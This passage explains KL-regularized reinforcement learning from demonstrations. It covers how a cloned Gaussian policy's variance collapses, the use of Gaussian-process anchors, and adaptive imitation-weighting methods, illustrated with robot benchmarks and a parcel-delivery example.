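Robot policies are often Gaussian, meaning the network outputs a mean action μ0 and a standard deviation σ0 for each state. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that the cloned policy's variance, σ0², collapses towards zero away from the demonstrations. Cloning uses the network's capacity to fit the recorded actions, and its objective does not require uncertainty elsewhere.

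If the agent's policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its KL divergence from the clone is

ln(σ0/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ0)²)/(2σ0²) − ½.

The table gives the divergence for an agent with σ = 0.1 whose mean is 0.5 away from the clone's. The last column is the slope of the divergence, (μ − μ0)/σ0², which measures how strongly the penalty pulls the agent back toward the clone.

| Clone's standard deviation, σ0 | KL (nats) | Pull towards the clone |
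|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,297 | 5,000 |

If the estimated value rises with slope Q′ as the agent moves away from the clone, its mean settles at a distance of σ0²·Q′/λ from the clone's mean. Cutting σ0 to a tenth therefore has the same effect on the agent's mean as multiplying λ by 100. The penalty is strongest in the states where the clone has the least information. Rudner and colleagues also prove that the gradients used in training grow without limit as σ0 approaches zero, which makes training unstable.

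One experiment kept the cloned policy's mean actions fixed, at 60% of optimal performance, and changed only the variance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the divergence and the gradients grew sharply, and the agents learned less well or failed. At even lower variances, the gradients became too large for the computer's arithmetic.

Setting a minimum variance caps the penalty but doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty still pulls the agent towards a poor mean action. The network clones in these experiments performed badly even with variances of at least about 0.01. Rewarding the clone for entropy didn't prevent the collapse, and averaging several networks didn't fully prevent it.

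Rudner and colleagues instead use a Gaussian process, which predicts by similarity to the stored demonstrations and becomes less certain further away from them. They tested it with 25 demonstrations on a simulated robot hand that had to open a door. The agent reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps, while AWAC, the strongest earlier method, needed four times as many.

A further test on the door task isolated the effect of variance by giving every anchor the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time without further training. Agents trained with variances from standard neural-network methods reached at most 20% success and then got worse, while those trained with the Gaussian process's variance reached nearly 100%. Training with an overconfident anchor can therefore produce an agent that performs far worse than one that simply copies the anchor's mean actions.

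Network clones don't always fail this badly. On the half-cheetah task with 15 demonstrations, groups of networks and another standard way of estimating uncertainty were competitive, though the Gaussian process scored highest and did just as well with a single demonstration. The Gaussian process takes longer to compute, raising the time per round of training from 12 to 16 seconds with 1,000 recorded steps and from 12 to 47 seconds with 15,000.

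This remedy conflicts with the pessimistic imitator, which asks for help in unfamiliar states. A Gaussian process instead loosens the anchor in those states, so the agent follows its value estimates where they are likely to be least accurate. In a simulator a mistake only provides more data, but if a mistake could be disastrous, asking for help is safer, provided someone is available to answer.

### Weakening the anchor when the demonstrator is poor

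Suppose a driver would deliver one more parcel by taking the ring road than by going through the town centre, but goes through the centre on 95% of mornings. With exact value estimates and λ = 1, an agent anchored to a perfect copy of the driver's behaviour takes the ring road only 13% of the time. At λ = 0.25 it does so 74% of the time, and at λ = 0.1 almost always. A smaller λ therefore helps when the demonstrator is poor, but it also weakens the protection against errors in the value estimates. If λ falls to a tenth of its original value while the estimation error only halves, the limit ε²/(2λ) becomes 2.5 times as large.

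A single imitation strength rarely suits every dataset. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that methods tuned for each dataset can fail badly when one setting is used for all of them. Their version of TD3+BC adjusts the balance between value and imitation during training, and discourages adjustments that would cause sudden changes in the value estimates or the cloning loss. With the same settings on 39 datasets, it improved on the baseline by an average of 35%. The demonstrator's quality still matters, because their bound on the remaining loss depends on how far the recorded behaviour is from the best policy.

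Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, strengthen the anchor in states where the agent has moved too far from the recorded actions and relax it in states where the agent is already close. Their method also imitates only the better recorded actions. Added to TD3+BC, it raised the total score on 12 simulated-robot datasets from 1,001 to 1,117. The gain was largest where the demonstrator was weak. On data from a half-trained hopper the score rose from 59 to 102, while the total on the three expert datasets hardly changed (314 to 315).

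Choosing which demonstrations to imitate has its own risk. When Luo and colleagues anchored the agent only to the most successful recordings in a varied dataset, performance dropped and became erratic, because those recordings covered only some of the states and the agent drifted in the rest. They solved this by selecting good actions state by state, so that each state kept at least one recorded action as an anchor. When the agent can then practise, they steadily reduce the penalty to zero. Practice let the agent correct its estimates by acting on them, and the total for the same 12 datasets rose to 1,219 after 250,000 steps.

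A fixed schedule reduces the influence of demonstrations whether or not they are still useful. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, criticise an earlier method for this and instead set the imitation weight by comparing value estimates. The agent trains ten critics and, in one version, weights each demonstrated action by the estimated probability that it is better than the agent's own choice. If the critics value the demonstrated action at 10 and the agent's at 12, with a standard deviation of 3 for each, the weight is 0.32. If the standard deviations fall to 0.5, the weight drops to 0.002.

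On a two-block stacking task, this version succeeded 84% of the time and a variant 92%. A method that also averaged ten critics but made all-or-nothing decisions about imitation succeeded 14% of the time. This was the largest gain on any task, but the stacking demonstrations were all successful, so it provides little evidence about poor demonstrators. On the six tasks with less reliable demonstrations, the variant's lead over the best competing method was smaller, and on one of them it was slightly behind.

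Zhu and colleagues prove that the weight on a poor demonstration shrinks to zero if the value estimates converge to the true optimal values and the critics' uncertainty vanishes. The weight on a good demonstration can also vanish if the critics' estimates are close together but wrong. At the station, the critics might value the blocked alley at 36 parcels and the driver's best action at 33, with standard deviations of 0.5, when the alley is worth only 25. The weight on the driver's action is then about 0.00001, so the anchor does almost nothing to keep the agent from choosing the alley.
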